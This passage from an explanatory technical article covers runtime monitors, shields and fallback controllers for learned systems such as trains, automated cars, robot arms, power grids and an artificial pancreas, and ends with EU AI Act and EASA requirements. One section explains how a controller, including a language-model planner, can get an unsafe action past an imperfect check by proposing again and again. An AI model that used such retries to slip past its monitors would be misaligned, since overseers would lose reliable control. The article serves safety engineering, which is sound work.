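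The repair comes with a proof that the new rules are consistent with what happened and that the agent can follow them. But the new guarantees may be weaker than the old ones, and the theorem does not account for which matters most. For example, letting the pump run despite methane whenever the water was high would also remove the contradiction, but could cause an explosion. The system also reacts only after an assumption has failed, and pausing is easier for a mine pump than for an aircraft. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that repair can be slow for large sets of rules, and that their logic needs a finite list of distinct situations, which is hard to draw up for continuous motion.

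### Shields for uncertain dynamics

Another approach is to admit from the start that the model is uncertain. In a second version of the train example, Feng and colleagues assume that a command u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. They prove the shield safe for any values within certain limits, and the system narrows the limits as it measures the train's acceleration. The braking rate that it can rely on is

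(lowest possible θ) × B − (highest possible φ).

If B is 1 metre per second squared, θ is at least 0.7 and φ is at most 0.1, the train's guaranteed deceleration is 0.6 metres per second squared, and it needs 750 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. If later measurements show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ is at most 0.05, the guaranteed deceleration rises to 0.85 and the stopping distance falls to about 529 metres.

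Each estimate has a small chance of being wrong, so the designers set a total allowed risk, such as one in a million, and the system deducts part of it each time it updates a limit. The system must not discard unfavourable measurements or reuse old ones in later updates, because either could make the limits look more certain than they are.

Because θ and φ are constants in this model, the limits can only narrow. If rain later makes the rails slippery, the train still uses the braking rate it learned on dry rails. The method is therefore better suited to a train whose brakes have an unknown but fixed strength than to one whose brakes or rails change.

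*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) covers environments where an action can have several possible results. Its method estimates the probability of each result from samples, calculates a range for that probability, and builds a shield that is safe for the worst probabilities in those ranges. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, the chance of breaking the safety rule stays below a chosen limit. Under mild conditions, the shield is also no stricter than necessary, in that it allows a policy whose reward is close to that of any policy that would be safe in the worst case.

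The range matters most when something dangerous has not yet happened. If a robot crosses a patch of floor ten times without slipping, a simple estimate puts the chance of a slip at zero, and a shield that used this estimate would not guard against slipping there. The 95% range that the group uses extends to 31% after those ten crossings, to 3.6% after 100 crossings without a slip, and to about 0.02% after 20,000.

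They tested the shields on two versions each of three tasks, including a form of *Pac-Man*, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each situation. Shields based on simple estimates often missed the required level of safety when the number of samples was small or moderate. The new shields met it whenever the group could build one, but the agents earned less reward when there were few samples. For a slippery version of *Pac-Man*, the smallest samples left too much uncertainty for any shield to meet the requirement. Each safety figure came from only 15 test episodes, averaged over three runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than the tests.

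No number of samples can prove that something never happens, so when designers do not know every possible result of an action, the method also requires them to assume a minimum probability for any result that can occur. A result rarer than that could be missing from the model. The samples must also come from the surroundings where the agent will work, because samples from a dry floor do not show that a robot's model is valid on a wet one.

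### Repeated proposals and states that look alike

In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) derive two limits on runtime checks for any controller, including language models that propose plans.

The first concerns repeated attempts. Suppose a check wrongly admits 5% of unsafe actions, and the controller may try again after each rejection. If every proposal is unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance of admitting at least one in ten tries is

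1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If each test has a 5% error rate and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 50 tries is 92%. Even a controller that isn't malicious can make repeated tries, since many learned planners routinely generate several options and try the next if one fails. Repetition adds no risk if the errors always occur together, but if they never coincide, ten tries raise the chance of an error to 50%. An engineer who doesn't know how the errors are related could keep the total at or below 5% over ten tests by allowing each an error rate of only 0.5%.

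Wan and colleagues recommend calculating the whole set of acceptable actions before considering any proposal. For the trolley, the check would work out which pushes are safe in every state consistent with the sensor readings, then accept any proposed push in that set. If the set contains no unsafe push, repeated proposals cannot get one accepted. Wan and colleagues prove that the greatest risk any controller could create at one decision, even with full knowledge of the check, equals the chance that the set contains an unsafe action.

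That risk still accumulates over time. If it is one in a million per decision and a machine makes ten decisions a second, the theorem guarantees only that the total risk over an hour is at most 3.6%. Wan and colleagues therefore prefer a single estimate of the machine's state that is reliable over the whole journey, followed by a deterministic calculation.

The second limit applies when two states look alike but need different actions. Suppose a car is following another at a distance that is safe on a dry road but not on ice. Let α be the largest acceptable chance that the monitor approves this distance on ice, and β the chance that it rejects the same distance on a dry road. Let δ measure how well the car's readings distinguish the two surfaces, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if the readings always tell them apart. Then

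α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If the monitor may approve the distance on ice only 1% of the time, it must reject that distance on a dry road at least 99% of the time when the surfaces look identical (δ = 0), and at least 69% of the time when δ is 0.3. Taking more readings helps only if they can reveal a difference between the surfaces. In the simplified tyre model, gentle braking produced the same wheel slip on dry road and snow, so repeating it would leave δ at zero.

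Wan and colleagues describe three ways round this limit. Designers can exclude one of the two states in advance, for example by keeping the car off the road in freezing weather. The car can take an action that is safe in both states, such as leaving enough distance to stop on ice. If no such action is available, it can switch to a fallback that engineers have certified separately.

The last option works only if the fallback is also safe in both states. If the monitor cannot identify the road surface, an emergency stop that relies on dry-road braking is not a safe fallback, because the road may not be dry. Wan and colleagues account for this danger with a separate term for the chance that the fallback's certificate fails. Better checks on the main controller's proposals do not reduce that chance.

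## What happens when learned systems hand over

A fallback can do well on average but badly in the cases that trigger it. Whether a handover helps also depends on how well the learned system would have handled those cases itself.

### The error rate that matters

Suppose a learned system faces 10,000 decisions and hands over the 500 most unusual to a fallback model. The fallback would err on 1% of all 10,000, but it errs on 15% of the 500 it receives. The learned system would have erred on 10% of those 500, and it errs on 0.2% of the rest.

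| Errors made by | 9,500 ordinary cases | 500 unusual cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 19 | 50 | 69 |
| Fallback alone | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Learned system with handover | 19 | 75 | 94 |

The handover raises the number of errors in unusual cases from 50 to 75. An engineer who compared the fallback's 1% average error rate with the learned system's 10% would expect it to cut them to 5.

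A fallback can rescue many of the learned system's failures and still do harm overall, because it may also spoil cases that the learned system would have got right. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, give a formula that separates the two effects. Let b be the learned system's success rate in the cases where the fallback might act, ρ the share of its failures that the fallback rescues, and β the share of its successes that the fallback spoils. The handover changes the success rate by

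ρ(1 − b) − βb.

In the example, b is 90%. If the fallback rescues 30 of the 50 failures and spoils 55 of the 450 successes, then ρ is 60%, β is about 12%, and the success rate falls by 5 percentage points. The handover helps only if ρ/β is greater than b/(1 − b), which is 9 here, so a fallback that rescues 60% of failures must spoil fewer than 6.7% of successes.

The required ratio of ρ to β depends on how often the learned system would have failed in the cases the monitor hands over. If it would have failed in half of them, ρ only has to exceed β. If it would have failed in 1%, ρ has to be more than 99 times β, so a monitor with many false alarms needs a fallback that almost never makes things worse.

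The formula counts all errors equally. If the learned system's errors are crashes and the fallback's are unnecessary stops, a handover that increases the number of errors may still be worthwhile.

### What would have happened without the fallback

Measuring ρ and β requires knowing how the same case would have ended without the fallback. A simulator can run each case with and without the fallback, and Sheng and colleagues did this with a simulated robot arm. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, controlled the arm and often stalled partway through a task. When a monitor detected a stall, a small neural network took over for 40 steps and then returned control. The group tested this network on four tasks, with 972 pairs of runs per task. They also tested a scripted retreat, which moves the arm's joints back to where they were 120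 steps earlier.

The network helped with only one task, hitting a block with a hammer, where it raised the success rate by 13.5 percentage points, from 54%. The scripted retreat raised the rate by 14.9 points when the same monitor triggered it, and by 15.3 when it started at a fixed time. The network had no detectable advantage over the script, although the group had tuned only the network's settings. The results were too uncertain to establish that the two are equally good. Some of the rescues in the network's training data were retreats, which may be why the two performed similarly.

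Pausing the arm changed the success rate by less than two points, so the backward movement does seem to matter. Success apparently fell by about 15 points when a more sophisticated fallback, a planner that could read the exact state of the simulation, took over at every alarm. The group did not save the paired results for that test, so they treat it as showing only the direction of the effect.

Counting rescues alone would have exaggerated the network's benefit. When the network intervened, 63.5% of the failed hammer runs succeeded. But 43.2% also succeeded when the group ran them again without any intervention, because the model's movements are partly random. The network also spoiled 29.1% of the successful runs, so the net change was

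0.635 × 0.46 − 0.291 × 0.54 ≈ 0.135.

On the other three tasks, neither the network nor the retreat produced a detectable gain. On one of them, placing an object to the left of another, the retreat spoiled more successes than a plain second attempt did, by 12.6 percentage points (the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 to 24). The script uses only the arm's joint angles, so it would make the same movement whether the object was standing or had fallen over. On a real robot, a badly timed retreat could also cause a collision.

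Sheng and colleagues calculate that resetting the scene and retrying after each failure would raise the hammer success rate by about 19.9 percentage points. This would not disrupt any successful runs, because the reset would happen only after a failure. But the robot would have to recognise the failure and put the objects back, and many emergencies do not allow a second attempt.

### Planners that share a forecast

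Le Large and colleagues tested Mosaic, a system that chooses between a rule-based and a learned planner for automated cars. The rule-based planner is PDM-Closed, and the learned one is a version of FlowDrive that uses some hand-written rules to choose among its own paths. At each step, both planners propose a path. A shared check rejects any path if it predicts that the car would cause a collision within two seconds, and a scoring formula chooses between the remaining paths. If the check rejects both, the car makes an emergency stop.

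The check rejected FlowDrive's path in 0.37% of steps, PDM-Closed's in 0.45% and both in 0.12%. PDM-Closed therefore had no acceptable path in about a third of the steps in which FlowDrive had none, roughly 70 times its average rate. If the rejections had been independent, the check would have rejected both paths in about 3 of the 166,806 steps, but it rejected both in 197. These real test results show the same pattern as the opening example. PDM-Closed was still a useful alternative, because it had an acceptable path in the other two-thirds of those steps.

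Each original planner caused 25 collisions in nuPlan's Val14 test, and Mosaic caused 16. The improvement came from the stricter check, not from choosing between two planners.

| Configuration | Collisions caused | Val14 score, reactive |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its original check | 25 | 92.2 |
| FlowDrive with its original check | 25 | 93.0 |
| Both planners, no check | 40 | 92.8 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared check | 17 | 92.4 |
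| FlowDrive with the shared check | 15 | 93.4 |
| Both planners with the shared check | 16 | 94.2 |

The original checks worked only below 5 metres per second and braked at about 4 metres per second squared. The shared check works at all speeds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

Using two planners raised the overall score. With the shared check, Mosaic scored zero in 17 of the Val14 scenes, while PDM-Closed alone scored zero in 28 and FlowDrive alone in 23. On interPlan, the benchmark of unusual scenes, Mosaic scored 54.1, PDM-Closed 42.7, and FlowDrive 44.1. In the ten scenes where crashed cars blocked the way, each planner alone scored zero, but Mosaic scored 29.8. Mosaic did no better than either planner in construction zones, where both scored about 18.

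The shared check predicts that other road users will keep their current velocity, and PDM-Closed makes the same prediction when it plans. If a car is about to turn across the road, the planner may propose a path that collides with it, and the check may accept that path. Le Large and colleagues examined the 16 remaining collisions and attributed ten to flaws in the benchmark, two to other road users, and four to the shared forecast and errors in the detected positions of objects. Adding a third planner would not correct the forecast, because the check would still use the same one.

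The emergency stop does not have to pass the check because there is no further fallback. It assumes the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, which is not possible on snow.

Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, shows how much a rule-based planner depends on forecasts it receives from elsewhere. UniAD is a learned model that uses camera images to detect other road users, forecast their motion, and plan a path. Look kept UniAD's detections and forecasts but replaced its planner with each of sixteen textbook planners in turn, and ran the tests on 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real drives and adds cars to them.

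Nine of the sixteen scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower. The best one scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's planner. It first searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles, then adjusts the car's speed and position to avoid where moving ones are forecast to be. The table gives average scores by type of added car, with one standard error for each difference.

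| Added car | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 45.4 | 26.6 | +18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Oncoming | 30.3 | 12.5 | +17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Crossing | 37.1 | 22.0 | +15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Same direction | 54.9 | 44.0 | +10.8 ± 3.4 |
| Several types | 30.9 | 21.1 | +9.8 ± 5.4 |
| None | 67.4 | 59.3 | +8.1 ± 3.0 |
| Steering at the vehicle | 12.9 | 13.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

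Avoiding a stationary car requires no forecast, and an oncoming car that stays on course is easy to forecast. UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner hit it in 13. But UniAD did not predict that a car would turn towards the vehicle, so the textbook planner, relying on UniAD's forecasts, avoided places where that car would not be. In the scenarios where the textbook planner lost the most points, UniAD's planner drove faster and had already passed by the time the other car arrived.

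UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In these runs, the textbook planner also hit a car in 131 (72%) and completed the route in 31. *Look* does not establish whether the detections or the planners caused those 131 pairs of crashes, because the textbook planner never ran with perfect information about the other cars. The textbook planner also drove from the start of every run, so it had more chances to avoid a crash than a fallback that takes over seconds beforehand.

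### Handing over from rules to a learned policy

Control can also pass to the learned system. Distelzweig and colleagues built a hybrid that uses PDM-Closed until all 15 of its paths score zero, meaning that each would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress. A learned policy then takes over. The hybrid simulates the policy's eight most likely actions for one second each and chooses the best.

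The policy learned in simulations where copies of itself drove all the cars. The table gives results from the 1,000 Waymo scenes with many interactions, where the test car meets different kinds of traffic.

| Other traffic | PDM-Closed: caused a collision | PDM-Closed: reached its goal | Hybrid: caused a collision | Hybrid: reached its goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM cars | 1.7% | 24.8% | 0.8% | 76.7% |
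| Aggressive learned drivers | 3.4% | 21.3% | 1.9% | 73.9% |
| Cautious learned drivers | 6.9% | 8.7% | 3.6% | 60.1% |
| Learned imitators of human drivers | 1.0% | 31.2% | 2.3% | 84.0% |
| Replayed human drivers | 3.1% | 21.2% | 11.5% | 70.2% |

The hybrid reached its goal far more often than PDM-Closed in every kind of traffic. It also caused about half as many collisions among IDM cars and the aggressive and cautious drivers, but nearly four times as many among replayed human drivers. Replayed cars cannot brake for the hybrid, which may explain part of that increase, but collisions also more than doubled among the learned imitators, which can brake.

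The learned policy has its own validity envelope, which depends on the traffic it was trained in. When it drove without the rules, it caused a collision in 0.5% of scenes among copies of itself and in 21.2% among replayed human drivers. The rules handed control to the policy when they produced no way forward. The policy usually produced one, but its choice was less reliable among drivers unlike those in its training.

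Simulating the policy's actions more than about a second ahead lowered the hybrid's score in these scenes. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to their fixed predictions of other cars, which ignore how those cars would respond. This made the hybrid too cautious in dense traffic.

### Fallbacks tested with a correct model

In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, Zhang (2026) tested a handover from a learned controller to an optimisation program. The controller sets the generators, batteries, capacitors and transformers of a simulated local power grid. Several neural networks predict how well each decision will turn out, and the controller hands over when their predictions disagree too much.

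Each prediction is a probability distribution of future reward. If P₁ to P_B are the predictions and P̄ is their average, the disagreement is

u = (1/B) Σ W(P_b, P̄)²,

where W measures the distance between two distributions. If each prediction were a single number, u would be the ordinary variance. Predictions of 10, 11 and 12 would give 0.67, and predictions of 2, 11 and 20 would give 54.

Zhang collected situations in which the learned controller did much worse than a reference controller, and set the threshold u so that 90% of them would cause a handover. In new tests, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of episodes and removed 94.0% of the critical constraint-cost gap, the extra penalty for unsafe voltages and overloaded lines that the learned controller incurs in such situations. With the threshold set to catch 80% of such situations, the optimiser took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed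 88.0% of the gap.

As a baseline, handing over a random 75.8% of episodes would remove 75.8% of the gap if the extra penalty were spread evenly over the episodes and the optimiser always removed it. The monitor removed 94%, but it did so by using the fallback most of the time.

The disagreement measure did have a clear advantage over checks of whether an input resembles the training data. Those checks detected unusual episodes almost as well, but they hardly indicated which episodes would go badly. Their rank correlation with lost reward was between −0.22 and −0.16, compared with 0.61 for the disagreement measure. A monitor has to predict poor performance, because there is no reason to hand over when the learned system handles an unusual case well.

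The test did not examine what happens when the optimiser's model of the grid is wrong. Zhang varied demand, solar output and prices, and added noisy and deliberately falsified sensor readings, but does not specify whether the optimiser received the falsified readings or the true ones. The grid itself never changed, and the optimiser used the same network, line resistances and device limits as the simulator. It did simplify the calculation, and it planned only one step at a time, so it could not save a battery's charge for the evening.

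Zhang lists ageing cables with higher impedance, which includes resistance, among the reasons for such a monitor. Suppose the voltage along a cable may fall by at most 5%, and the optimiser chooses settings that should produce a fall of 4%. If the cable's resistance has risen by half, the real fall is about 6%. The handover would replace a learned controller that the monitor has flagged as unreliable with an optimiser whose error the monitor does not measure. In terms of the opening example, the test's design set the fallback's error rate in the handed-over cases close to zero.

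A fallback can also lack the power to correct a mistake. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes and should keep their blood glucose between 4 and 11 millimoles per litre. Too much insulin can make glucose dangerously low, and a pump cannot remove insulin, so the fallback can only switch the pump off.

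The monitor therefore has to act before a dose. It simulates giving the proposed dose and then switching the pump off. If glucose would later fall below 4, the monitor rejects the dose. The Simplex guarantee covers only low glucose. The check does not count glucose above 11 as unsafe, and switching the pump off does not lower it.

The check also relies on a model of the patient. Suppose a patient's glucose is 7 and the model predicts that the insulin already given will lower it by 2.5, to 4.5. If the patient is twice as sensitive to insulin as the modeled patient, glucose will fall to 2 even with the pump off. Phan and colleagues note that a learned controller may perform badly when the patient does not match its training model. The same mismatch could make the safety check wrong, so the monitor and fallback would be least reliable for the patients whose controller is most likely to perform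 badly. Phan's group planned to add methods from L1Simplex to handle this mismatch.

### Training a learned system on its fallback

While the pump is off during an emergency, the artificial pancreas's learned controller keeps proposing doses, which the system simulates but does not give. The system penalises the controller for any dose that would have required the fallback, and retrains it. The controller takes over again once a simulation predicts no further handover in the next ten steps.

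Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a poorly trained controller. Of its first 400 runs, 250 led to a handover, but none of the next 9,600 did. In a separate test without the fallback, the original controller reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs. After retraining, which took only 61 updates, it did so in none. The controller learned to avoid a boundary that came from the patient model, so these results do not show how it would treat a patient the model does not fit.

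How the fallback is used in training also matters. Phan and colleagues trained some controllers to balance a pendulum while the fallback replaced every dangerous command, and these controllers learned from the replacements. They trained others by penalizing them for their own dangerous commands. In 1,000 test runs, the first group always eventually gave a dangerous command, and the second group never did. A controller that isn't penalized for its own dangerous commands during training can remain permanently dependent on the fallback.

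Rule-based planners can also provide training data for learned drivers. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran three such planners in simulation: IDM, PDM-Closed and a version of IDM that can change lanes. They recorded each planner's path and the rules and comparisons that led to it, then used both to train a model to drive from camera images.

Learning the reasons helped the model reproduce the paths. With three cameras, its average error over three seconds fell from 0.47 to 0.26, and the share of paths that missed the target by more than a set amount fell from 8.3% to 6.4%. The choice of teacher mattered more. When the lane-changing version of IDM was the only teacher, about 30% of paths missed by that much, because that planner handles turns and junctions poorly. The best results came from choosing the most reliable planner for each type of scene.

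These figures measure agreement with rule-based planners, not safety. Gao and colleagues compared the model's paths with those the planners had chosen, and they acknowledge that the model inherits the planners' limits. They also kept only runs in which the planner finished without a collision or leaving the road. This removes bad examples but leaves the model with none from scenes in which every planner failed.

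If engineers then used one of the teachers as the learned driver's fallback, the two would tend to fail in the same scenes. The fallback would handle fewer of the scenes where the learned driver fails, so ρ would fall. An independent fallback with a worse average record could be more useful.

### What the law and aviation guidance require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", and must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions. The article does not require a separate accuracy figure for the backup, or for the cases when the backup acts. A developer could therefore comply with the redundancy provision by adding a fallback whose validity envelope nobody has measured,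 although the Act's general duties to test a system and manage its risks might expose the gap. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars or civil aircraft, which the Act leaves largely to their own sectors' laws.

In 2024 EASA, the European aviation regulator, published guidance that developers should define the conditions in which a machine-learned component performs as required, and monitor whether its inputs stay within them. If too much risk remains, they should add further protection, such as a switch to a conventional backup.

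For the learned component, this comes close to requiring a validity envelope. A conventional backup falls under the ordinary certification rules. For large aeroplanes, these rules require equipment to perform as intended in the aircraft's operating and environmental conditions, and under the accompanying guidance engineers should look for single causes that could disable several systems at once. The rules and guidance address the handover problem more directly than Article 15 does, but through engineering analysis rather than an error rate measured in the cases that trigger the backup. The analysis also depends on which conditions regulators include, and the official icing conditions in force before the Air France 447 accident were too narrow.
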